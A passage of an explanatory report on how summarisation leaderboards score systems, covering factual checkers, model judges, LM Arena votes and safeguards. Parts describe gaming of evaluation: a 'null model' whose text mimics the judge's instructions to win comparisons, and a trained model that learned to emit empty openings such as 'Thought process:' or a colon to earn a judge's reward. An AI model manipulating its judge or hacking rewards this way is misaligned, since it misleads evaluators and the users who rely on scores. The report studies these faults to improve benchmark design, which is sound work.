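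Errors of this size shrink the visible differences between models. Let $s$ be the share of hallucinated summaries that the checker catches and $f$ the share of sound ones that it wrongly flags. If two models' true hallucination rates are $h_1$ and $h_2$, the difference between their measured rates is:

$$H_1 - H_2 = (s-f)(h_1-h_2)$$

Balanced accuracy is $(s+1-f)/2$, so an average of 65.8% means that $s-f$ is about 0.32. A true gap of five points between models would then appear on the leaderboard as 1.6 points. The ranking would stay the same if $s$ and $f$ were equal for every model, but they may not be. If a checker wrongly flags accurate paraphrases more often than copied sentences, models that copy would rank above models that rephrase, even when both make equally few errors.

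Tamber and colleagues compared the leaderboard's ranking of ten models in FaithBench with a ranking based on human annotations. The leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order (tau = 0.29), while their alternative, FaithJudge, got six wrong (tau = 0.73). The comparison probably favours FaithJudge, because the human ranking is based on 75 unusually hard articles and the existing leaderboard uses a broader set.

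FaithJudge is a language model that is given people's annotations of other summaries of the same article before it judges a new one. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, it caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 sound ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%. But people must annotate about ten summaries of every article in advance, so an organiser needs a lot of new annotation to replace the articles once developers have started to tune their models to them.

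Some disagreements have no correct answer. FaithBench has a category for "benign" hallucinations, which are absent from the article but supported by general knowledge. For example, a summary might add the country to a city's name. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 summaries in this category. A reader might welcome such an addition in a news summary and object to it in a summary of a contract, so a single hallucination rate can't suit both uses.

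### FACTS Grounding

At launch, FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) included a check for models that avoid errors by not answering the question. Each of its 1,719 examples combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request written by a person. Some requests are for summaries, but others are for answers or rewritten documents, so the total score does not measure summarisation alone. A group of judge models decides whether the document supports the whole response and whether the response adequately answers the request. A response that fails either test counts as inaccurate.

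*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could "hack" a factual score if uninformative replies were not disqualified. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons that a company's revenue fell, and the reply says that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The financial report fully supports this reply, but the user learns nothing from it. According to Maxim AI's *Ensuring responsible AI*, disqualifying such replies in the leaderboard's original version lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and changed the ranking slightly.

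The relevance test should also penalise a model for returning an entire document, if the judges decide that this doesn't answer the request. It is less likely to penalise copying the right passages, because they are both supported by the document and relevant to the user. FACTS Grounding rewards useful extraction but has no separate score for whether the result is concise or well written.

The second version, from December 2025, kept the same requests and changed the judges. The original had three, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The new one has Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and averages their verdicts. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human labels on 320 responses. The published percentages imply the following counts:

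| Judge model | Unsupported responses caught (of 68) | Supported responses passed (of 252) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 210 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 183 | 71.6% |

A judge that passed everything would be correct 78.8% of the time, more often than either judge model, because most of the responses were supported. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to finding supported and unsupported responses. Both judges scored about 65 out of 100, compared with 44 for a judge that passed everything.

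These errors also limit what the leaderboard's top scores can show. The two judges rejected 17% and 27% of the responses that people considered fully supported. If the same rates applied to the leaderboard, a perfect model would score about 78%. In March 2026, the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 was leading with 76.17%. The judges' mistakes may therefore account for some of the gap between that score and 100%. The error rates must vary between models, though, because OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 29.3%. If the rates were the same for every model, even a model whose responses were all unsupported would have scored higher than that. Disqualified responses could explain part of the difference.

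The two factual leaderboards also rank models differently. Gemini 3 Pro, which missed Vectara's top 25, came fourth of 15 on FACTS Grounding with 69.0%, close behind GPT-5 with 69.6%. Both rankings could be right, because the leaderboards use different documents, requests and checkers, and FACTS also penalises unhelpful answers. But a developer can cite whichever ranking makes its model look more truthful.

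Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions, runs the models itself and keeps some of the requests private. This prevents developers from choosing favourable scoring settings or tuning their models on the full test, which are both weaknesses of leaderboards that take their scores from papers.

### Asking a language model for a score

A model judge can rate any quality that someone can describe in words. One of the best-known methods is G-Eval, which Yang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. The language model receives a definition of one quality, such as coherence, and first writes a list of steps for evaluating it. It then reads the article and the summary, follows the steps and gives a score, usually from 1 to 5. Language models tend to repeat the same whole number for many summaries, so G-Eval weights each possible score $k$ by the probability $p(k)$ that the model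 assigns to it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k)$$

If the model assigns a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the summary's score is 4.4. With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.51 with SummEval's expert ratings, far above ROUGE's.

*AllSummedUp* tried to reproduce results of this kind in 2025 with judges that anyone can download. The table gives their Spearman correlations with the SummEval ratings and the time needed to score all 1,600 summaries. SEval-Ex also uses a large language model, but breaks texts into single statements. UniEval is a much smaller model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a summary, and BARTScore measures the probability that BART assigns to the text.

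| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.52 | 4.4 hours |
| G-Eval, Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.48 | 17.7 hours |
| SEval-Ex, Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 10.6 hours |
| UniEval | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 5 minutes |
| BARTScore | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 32 seconds |
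| ROUGE-1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 11 seconds |

*AllSummedUp* concludes that the metrics closest to human judgment also take the most computation and are the least stable. At these speeds, measured on a single graphics card, scoring one system on all 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test articles would take G-Eval about 32 hours with Gemma and more than five days with Qwen, compared with less than two minutes for ROUGE. A company with more hardware could do the work much faster.

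G-Eval's results also depended heavily on the judge. Replacing Gemma with the larger Qwen reduced agreement with people on every quality, and neither model's fluency scores had any useful relation to the experts'. Changing a leaderboard's judge could therefore alter its ranking even if the summaries stayed the same. If the judge were a commercial model and its owner withdrew it, nobody could recompute the old scores. *AllSummedUp* also cites experiments in which adding a space to the instructions, or running the same model again, altered the output.

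The evidence for a general trade-off is less convincing. UniEval's average correlation over the four qualities was 0.43, compared with 0.42 for G-Eval with Gemma, and UniEval took about one fiftieth of the time. The published tables show how results differ between judges and from earlier papers, but not how much they vary between repeated runs of the same judge. The comparison with earlier papers also appears to contain a mistake, because the reference values for G-Eval are identical to UniEval's on all four qualities. For relevance, this implies an original correlation of 0.42, but Yang Liu and colleagues reported 0.55. G-Eval's relevance result therefore fell slightly in the new test instead of rising by 0.10, as the comparison implies.

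### Biases towards length and familiar writing

Model judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality, most clearly length. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, a model judge compares a system's answers to general requests with those of a fixed baseline. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues had the baseline model compete against itself. It won 22.9% of the comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be wordy. They then used a statistical model to estimate the result for answers of equal length, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. This kind of correction helps, but readers sometimes prefer a longer summary because it contains more of what they need, and the correction may remove some of that advantage too.

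Judges also tend to score their own output higher. Maxim AI reports that in the original FACTS Grounding test, models scored their own responses 3.23% higher on average. With two judges, a bonus of about three points from one of them would add only about 1.6 points to the average. That is smaller than most gaps on the leaderboard, but enough to reverse the order of models as close as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The grounding scores from December 2025 are not strong evidence of bias. The top four models all came from Google or OpenAI, which make the judges, but other OpenAI models were near the bottom.

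The most direct evidence for summaries comes from the G-Eval paper, in which Yang Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score news summaries by GPT-3.5 and by the freelance writers whom Zhang and colleagues had hired. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher scores on average, even among pairs where people had preferred the freelancer's summary. If a leaderboard used such a judge, developers could raise their scores by making their systems write more like the judge, whether or not readers liked the result.

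The judge's input includes whatever a system submits, so a submission can also interfere with the judging. In a 2024 paper on cheating automatic benchmarks, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that returned the same text for every request. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions and confused the judge about which answer it was comparing. The null model won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, even after the correction for length. It was a deliberate attack, like the full stop that beat every summariser on BERTScore, and an organiser who read any of the answers would have noticed it.

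### Training against a judge

Few developers would submit a null model, but many train their systems with a judge's scores as the reward. Stiennon and colleagues showed in 2020 that summaries get worse when a system is optimised too hard against a learned reward. This risk remains with more capable judges.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yulai Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. A judge model rewarded a language model for matching the correct answers to reasoning questions. The language model learned to produce only short openings such as "Thought process:", because the judge often marked these as correct. In further tests, even a single colon could earn a reward from several well-known models. Training a judge on examples of such empty answers made it much more resistant to them. These tasks had definite answers, so a judge of summaries, which has no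 such answer to check against, might be easier or harder to fool.

The closest leaderboard-level evidence comes from the WMT25 translation contest, where Shy-hunyuan-MT placed lower in the human ranking than in the automatic one, though its developers had trained it on a learned metric as well as a model judge. No published study has yet had people rate a summarisation system before and after training against a leaderboard's own judge.

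### Votes on LM Arena

Voting puts people back in charge of the ranking. On LM Arena, a visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site names the models only after the vote. It converts the votes into ratings so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

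A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them (ignoring ties), and one that leads by 10 points should win 51.4%. Developers can't memorise the test because visitors keep writing new requests.

The rating measures which answer visitors like at first sight, so it rewards answers that are pleasant and look thorough. LM Arena's analysis in 2024 found that longer answers and heavier formatting attracted votes. The site responded with "style control", which estimates how much length and formatting contribute to the votes and removes their effect from the ratings.

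*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, examined about two million votes on 243 models and found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model, then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good but their ratings varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest rating would be about 10 points too high on average.

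Singh and colleagues also found that companies had unequal access to the votes and requests, which they can use for training. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. To test whether this was an advantage, they trained a model with different amounts of arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests from the site scored by a model judge, more than doubled, from 23.5% without the data to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of its training mixture.

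LM Arena's organisers rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that one company's decision to submit more versions was not unfair to the others. They also disputed the paper's counts of open models and its simulations of how much a company could gain by selecting the best version. They pointed out that the 112% figure came from ArenaHard, not from votes on the site. Once a model is public, new votes should gradually correct a rating that was too high by luck.

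This last defence works only if people vote on the same version that developers release. In April 2025, Meta advertised the second-place rating of an experimental Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The publicly downloadable version later ranked around 32nd. LM Arena said Meta had not followed the policy as the organisers understood it, and changed the rules to prevent a repeat. Many of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the Llama case doesn't depend on the paper's estimates.

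Small distortions matter more now, because the leading models are closer together.

Even if the voting were perfectly fair, the overall rating would be weak evidence of how well a model summarises, because it also covers requests for advice, code, jokes and much else. Someone who pastes in a long report and asks for a summary often hasn't read the report, and so can't tell whether an important point is missing or a figure is wrong. The RoSE experiments suggest that such a person would vote largely on length. When people in those experiments rated summaries without seeing the article, their ratings closely tracked the length of the summary.

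### How the kinds compare

The table shows the easiest way for a developer to raise its score on each kind of leaderboard, and what the organisers can do about it.

| Kind of leaderboard | What the score measures | Cheapest way to gain | Known safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual classifier (Vectara) | share of summaries without unsupported statements | copy sentences, or refuse risky articles | length limit, published answer rate and length |
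| Factual check with a relevance test (FACTS Grounding) | share of responses that are supported and answer the request | copy the relevant passages | disqualification of evasive answers, private requests |
| Model judge (G-Eval, AlpacaEval) | the judge's opinion of a described quality | write at greater length, or in the judge's own style | correction for length, several judges from different companies |
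| Votes (LM Arena) | what visitors prefer at first sight | test many versions and publish the best, or polish the formatting | style control, fresh votes on the released version |

The easiest way to score well on a factual leaderboard is to copy sentences from the source. This is much less harmful to readers than the broken sentences that can top a ROUGE table, because a copied sentence is at least readable and usually true. Model judges and votes can reward good writing that ROUGE ignores, but they are most easily misled about factual accuracy, since a false statement in fluent prose looks the same as a true one to anyone who doesn't check the source.

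## How can a leaderboard be designed to reward better summaries?

The organisers of a leaderboard choose who computes the scores, which documents the systems summarise, what the table shows and when people read the summaries. Each choice can remove a known fault but usually has a drawback. Three projects from 2021 tried many of these choices: GEM, a benchmark with many tasks and metrics; GENIE, which collects human ratings for each entry; and bidimensional leaderboards, which rank metrics as well as systems.

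### One scoring program

Published ROUGE scores are hard to compare because developers use different software and settings. If developers submit summaries instead of scores, the organisers can score every entry with the same program. When Fabbri and colleagues did this, T5 moved ahead of BART and PEGASUS.

GEM began with 11 datasets, including XSum, in 18 languages (Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues, 2021, *The GEM Benchmark*). By 2022 it had 40 datasets in 51 languages, and developers could upload their systems' output to a website that computed the scores (Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022, *GEMv2*). GEM also keeps the output, so researchers can rescore old systems when a better metric appears or someone finds an error in the scoring software. They couldn't do this with scores copied from papers.

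An official scoring program needs maintenance. GEM's first version ran every metric in a single program, but the metrics needed conflicting software and more computing power than some participants had. In the second version, a metric can run in its own isolated environment. A mistake in the official program would still affect every entry, but the organisers could correct all the scores at once.

### Hidden and renewed test documents

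Keeping the test documents hidden prevents developers from tuning a system to them or picking whichever version happens to do best on them. The documents still need replacing, because each published score reveals a little about them and published texts end up in the training data of language models.

For its 2024 contest, GEM supplied no training data and used some unpublished test sets, according to GEM's *Shared Task* (2024). One task was to turn short lists of facts into prose. The organisers made a counterfactual version of each list by swapping names, so that Lady Gaga might get Barack Obama's birth year. They also made a fictional version with invented names. A system that relies on memorised facts about real people should do worse on both versions.

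*The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings of how well systems avoided adding to the facts they were given. OSU-CompLing, a fine-tuned language model, scored 4.91 out of 7 with true facts but only 4.28 with fictional ones. RDFpyrealb, a program based on hand-written rules, scored almost the same on both, at 5.27 and 5.25, but dropped from 5.47 to 5.00 on lists with unfamiliar types of fact, for which it had no tailored rules. A single public test set would have hidden both weaknesses.

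New documents make progress harder to measure. At DUC, a higher score could simply mean that the year's articles were easier. Leaderboards can address this by running some older systems on the new documents too, which is easy if a model can be downloaded but impossible if it is a commercial one that its owner has withdrawn.

### Length limits

Longer summaries tend to get higher ROUGE scores and better ratings from people who haven't read the article. In Sun and colleagues' tests, raising TextRank's limit from 50 to 70 words added 1.8 ROUGE-1 points, more than three times the gain typically reported for a new system.

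A word limit removes most of this advantage, but no limit suits every article and reader, and a strict one penalises useful detail. Organisers could instead publish the average length of each system's summaries and compare only systems with similar averages. GEM's 2024 summarisation rules set no word limit but made compactness one of the qualities for people to judge.

### Entries that ought to lose

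Organisers can also enter dummy systems whose correct rank they already know. Lead-3 and randomly chosen sentences should rank below a good summariser. Mu and Lim's broken sentences, a single full stop and a fluent summary of the wrong article should rank at the bottom. If any of these beats a real system in some column, that column has a fault that developers could exploit. These entries take almost no effort to add, but they expose only the tricks that someone has thought of.

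The result can be hard to interpret. In January 2022, Lead-3 ranked first of 26 entries on the CNN/DailyMail table from *Bidimensional Leaderboards* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021). The table ranked systems by COMET, a metric designed for translation, because it agreed best with expert ratings of the summaries. COMET may overrate copied text. But Lead-3 had also come fourth of ten in Huang and colleagues' count of errors, so the opening sentences it copies may be good summaries of news. A surprising winner is a reason for organisers to read some of the output before they trust the ranking.

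### Several scores without a total

A single overall score can make very different systems look equal. The table gives GEM's human ratings, out of 7, for English texts from three systems. The last column is a simple average, which GEM did not publish.

| System | Nothing left out | Nothing added | Grammar | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.89 | 5.66 | 6.04 | 5.98 | 5.89 |
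| RDFpyrealb | 5.57 | 5.24 | 4.44 | 4.60 | 4.96 |
| OSU-CompLing | 4.73 | 4.56 | 5.15 | 5.23 | 4.92 |

RDFpyrealb's text is accurate but clumsy, while OSU-CompLing's reads better but contains more mistakes. Their average scores are almost the same, though most users would prefer one to the other.

Automatic metrics can conflict in the same way. In GEM's first results for restaurant descriptions, an older neural network beat T5 on ROUGE-1, by 75.0 to 72.6, but T5 was ahead on BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, by 0.384 to 0.252. Separate columns for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L would have added little, because all three count shared words and all three favoured the older network.

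Without a total, a developer can advertise whichever column is most flattering, and a reader in a hurry gets no simple answer. Those drawbacks are acceptable when the systems have different strengths. SaarLST has the highest rating in every column, so readers can see that it is the best of the three without a total.

### Declared ties

Deutsch and colleagues found that a ROUGE-1 gap of less than half a point barely predicts which system people would prefer. An organiser who keeps a ROUGE column could therefore give such systems the same rank. A confidence interval is not enough to set this margin, because with 11,490 articles the average ROUGE score varies little by chance, and a precisely measured difference in shared words may still not matter to readers.

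For human ratings, Sedoc and colleagues used Tukey's test, which compares every pair of systems and allows for the number of comparisons. Systems that share a letter are tied:

| System | Nothing added, familiar types of fact | Group |
|---|---|---|
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | 5.62 | A |
| SaarLST | 5.50 | A, B |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.48 | A, B |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.47 | A, B |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.38 | B |

The top system is significantly better than the fifth, but the three between them are tied with both. An ordinary ranking would have ranked the five systems first to fifth.

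However, a new system will seldom take first place alone, which gives developers less reason to enter. Several small, real improvements could also go unnoticed if each new system only ties with the one before it. Comparing every entry with a fixed older system as well would show the accumulated gain.

### Human ratings on submission

*GENIE* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a leaderboard that makes human evaluation almost as convenient for developers as a ROUGE leaderboard. A developer uploads a system's output, and the website sends a sample to paid online workers and publishes their average rating with a 95% confidence interval. For longer texts, the workers rate 300 examples per entry, at a cost of about $350. Every system is rated on the same random sample of examples, which makes comparisons fairer.

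GENIE also uses deliberately bad entries to check its workers. It replaces 5% of the examples with human-written answers, and another 5% with human-written answers to a different question, which look plausible but are nearly always wrong. Khashabi and colleagues found that some workers began carefully and then clicked at random, and that these workers could complete up to half of all the tasks. In one translation evaluation, the planted examples helped the team identify and remove five of 88 workers.

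The results for XSum show why the intervals matter:

| System | Human rating (0 to 100) | 95% interval | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous entry | 50.6 | 47.6 to 53.6 | 35.8 |
| PEGASUS | 48.7 | 45.3 to 51.8 | 39.1 |
| T5 | 47.5 | 44.2 to 50.8 | 37.9 |

The entry with the highest human rating had the lowest ROUGE score, but the three intervals overlap heavily. With intervals this wide, and assuming independent errors, two systems would need to be about 4.5 points apart for a clear result. GENIE's ratings therefore don't show that ROUGE's ranking was wrong.

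GENIE had ranked about 50 entries from 10 research groups across all its tasks when Khashabi and colleagues described it. It is unclear whether it still accepts submissions. GEM is still active as a research workshop and held its fifth meeting in San Diego in July 2026, according to ACL's *The Fifth Generation, Evaluation & Metrics Workshop*. Its proceedings grew from 17 papers in 2021 to 77 in 2026, according to *Workshop on Natural Language Generation, Evaluation, and Metrics (GEM)*.

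### How many judgments are enough?

Suppose people see two systems' summaries of the same article and choose the better one. If the systems are equally good, each should win half the time. Let $p_1$ be the true share of people who prefer the better system. The number of independent judgments needed to detect the preference is about:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-0.5}\right)^2$$

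The usual standard is a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equal systems and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. This gives $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$. For a true preference of 55%, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40 and the denominator is 0.05, so *n* is about 780. The next table applies the formula to ten systems, which form 45 pairs.

| True preference | Judgments for one pair | Leader against nine rivals | All 45 pairs |
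|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 44,100 | 220,500 |
| 55% | 780 | 7,020 | 35,100 |
| 60% | 190 | 1,710 | 8,550 |

GENIE pays about $1.17 per rated example for longer texts. At that price, detecting a 55% preference would cost about $900 for one pair of systems, $8,200 for the leader against nine rivals and $41,000 for all 45 pairs. Carefully comparing two summaries with a full article would probably cost more. Testing all 45 pairs at a 5% significance threshold would also produce about two false differences on average if all ten systems were equal. A simple correction, dividing the threshold by 45, raises the requirement to about 1,680 judgments per pair.

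A rating formula like LM Arena's reduces the number of judgments needed for the full comparison, because a judgment between A and B also helps to place A relative to C. If preferences fit the formula, about 157 judgments for each of the 45 pairs, or roughly 7,000 in total, would estimate every gap as precisely as 780 direct judgments of that pair. The formula fits badly if, for example, readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

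Small studies can miss real improvements and exaggerate the ones they find. With 100 judgments, a system must win at least 61 for the result to be statistically significant. A system that people truly prefer 55% of the time would manage this only about 13% of the time, and its lead would then look more than twice as large as it is. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns of both problems and finds that many experiments in language research are too small to avoid them. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for reporting human evaluations, therefore asks researchers for a calculation like the one above.

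The judgments also have to be independent. Five judgments of the same article provide less information than one judgment each of five different articles. In a test on question answering, Khashabi and colleagues compared three ratings per example with one rating per example on three times as many examples. Spreading the same number of ratings over more examples gave noticeably steadier scores. An organiser should also use many judges, because one person's taste can affect hundreds of choices.

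Because of these numbers, organisers usually have people compare only the leading entries. This can miss a system that the metrics undervalue, as can happen at WMT. A summarisation leaderboard could reduce that risk by having people compare the top systems from each column and a few lower-ranked systems chosen at random.

### Combining human and automatic scores

A small human sample may happen to contain easy articles, and automatic scores can correct for this. Suppose people rate a system's summaries of *n* random articles, with an average of $\bar h_n$, while a metric scores its summaries of all *N* articles. If $\bar m_n$ and $\bar m_N$ are the metric's averages on the sample and on the full set, a better estimate of the human rating is:

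$$\hat h = \bar h_n - \beta\,(\bar m_n - \bar m_N)$$

Here β is how much the human rating typically rises when the metric rises by one. If β is 2, and the 100 rated summaries have an average human rating of 3.70 and a metric score of 0.62, compared with 0.60 for the full set, the corrected rating is 3.70 − 2 × (0.62 − 0.60) = 3.66.

When *N* is much larger than *n*, the method reduces the number of human judgments needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the human ratings of individual summaries. COMET's correlation on CNN/DailyMail was 0.41, which would reduce the judgments needed by 17%, from 780 to about 650. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because metrics are worse at distinguishing similar systems. Arun Chaganty and colleagues, who proposed this approach for language systems in 2018, saved only 7% to 13% on summarisation and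 question answering. Halving the number of judgments would require a correlation of about 0.71.

The correction doesn't require the metric to be fair. If a developer has inflated the metric score, the inflation affects $\bar m_n$ and $\bar m_N$ alike and cancels out. But the rated articles must be a random sample, and people must rate every new system.

Bidimensional leaderboards save much more by not requiring new human ratings. Metric developers submit programs, which the site tests against existing expert ratings and then runs on every system. Kasai and colleagues also combine the metrics into a weighted sum:

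$$\hat h = \sum_j w_j m_j$$

The weights $w_j$ were chosen to predict the expert ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty that kept only three metrics. To imitate the arrival of a new system, a test withheld each system's human ratings in turn and predicted them from the rest. For Chinese-to-English translation, the combination had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings, compared with 0.55 for the best single metric.

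On CNN/DailyMail, the combination reached only 0.29, well below COMET's 0.41, mainly because one unusual entry distorted the weights. This entry was a version of GPT-2 that had not learned from the dataset's reference summaries. Without it, the combination did better than COMET. This is a serious weakness, since GPT-3 was also a new kind of system when readers preferred it and ROUGE ranked it last. Weights learned from old systems are least reliable for a very different system, so such an entry needs human ratings of its own.

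The published bidimensional rankings date from January 2022, and it is unclear whether the site is still updated. Translation has a similar contest for metrics, which WMT (2026) ran again this year. Kasai and colleagues note that developers of translation systems seldom adopt new metrics from the contest, perhaps because the developers have to install and run the metrics themselves. A bidimensional leaderboard removes that step.

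### Cheaper judges and slow results

Human ratings are expensive, so substitutes are tempting. In GEM's contest, four model judges produced 184,308 ratings for under $60 in fees, though one ran on the team's own hardware. Their rankings mostly matched people's, but they often gave the maximum score and produced more ties than people did. They also rated RDFpyrealb's accuracy higher than people did. Such judges could still serve as the metric in the correction formula, which would remove a consistent bias.

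In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) tried to test metrics without human ratings. They used a language model to damage reference texts to known degrees; a good metric should give the most damaged texts the lowest scores. For summarisation, the correlation between the resulting ranking of metrics and the human-based ranking ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the model and its instructions. An organiser would still need human ratings to know where in that range their own setup fell.

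Human evaluation can also be slow. GEM's entrants submitted their output in April 2024, and the organisers planned to publish human results before the summer. The English and Spanish results for the fact-to-text task didn't appear until autumn 2025, and the Swahili ratings, including those for summaries, were still unfinished then. A leaderboard could publish automatic rankings at once, label them provisional, and check the leaders against human ratings later.

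Judges' standards may also shift over years, although GENIE's question-answering ratings were broadly stable when Khashabi and colleagues repeated them on three days. In the 2017, 2020 and 2023 editions of a related contest, human-written texts ranked in the first or second group. GEM's judges put human-written texts from the 2020 edition in the third or fourth group, probably in part because modern systems write so fluently. An organiser should therefore have each new set of judges also rate the previous leader, instead of comparing new ratings with old ones.

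### When the new rule becomes the target

Developers can optimise for any published scoring rule, including human preference. A team that trains its model on earlier votes may end up producing the longer, more polished summaries that people like before they have read the article. In 2021 GEM's organisers planned to score entries partly with metrics they had not announced, and after the 2024 contest they delayed the release of half the human ratings. Secrecy makes a score harder to exploit, but developers can still learn roughly what it rewards from the results, and outsiders can't check metrics or ratings that are withheld.

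A stronger safeguard would be an occasional test that doesn't count towards the ranking. Organisers could measure how well people answer questions using the leading summaries, or how long experts take to correct them, and change the task each time. If a column's scores kept rising while results on these tests didn't improve, organisers would have good reason to retire that column.
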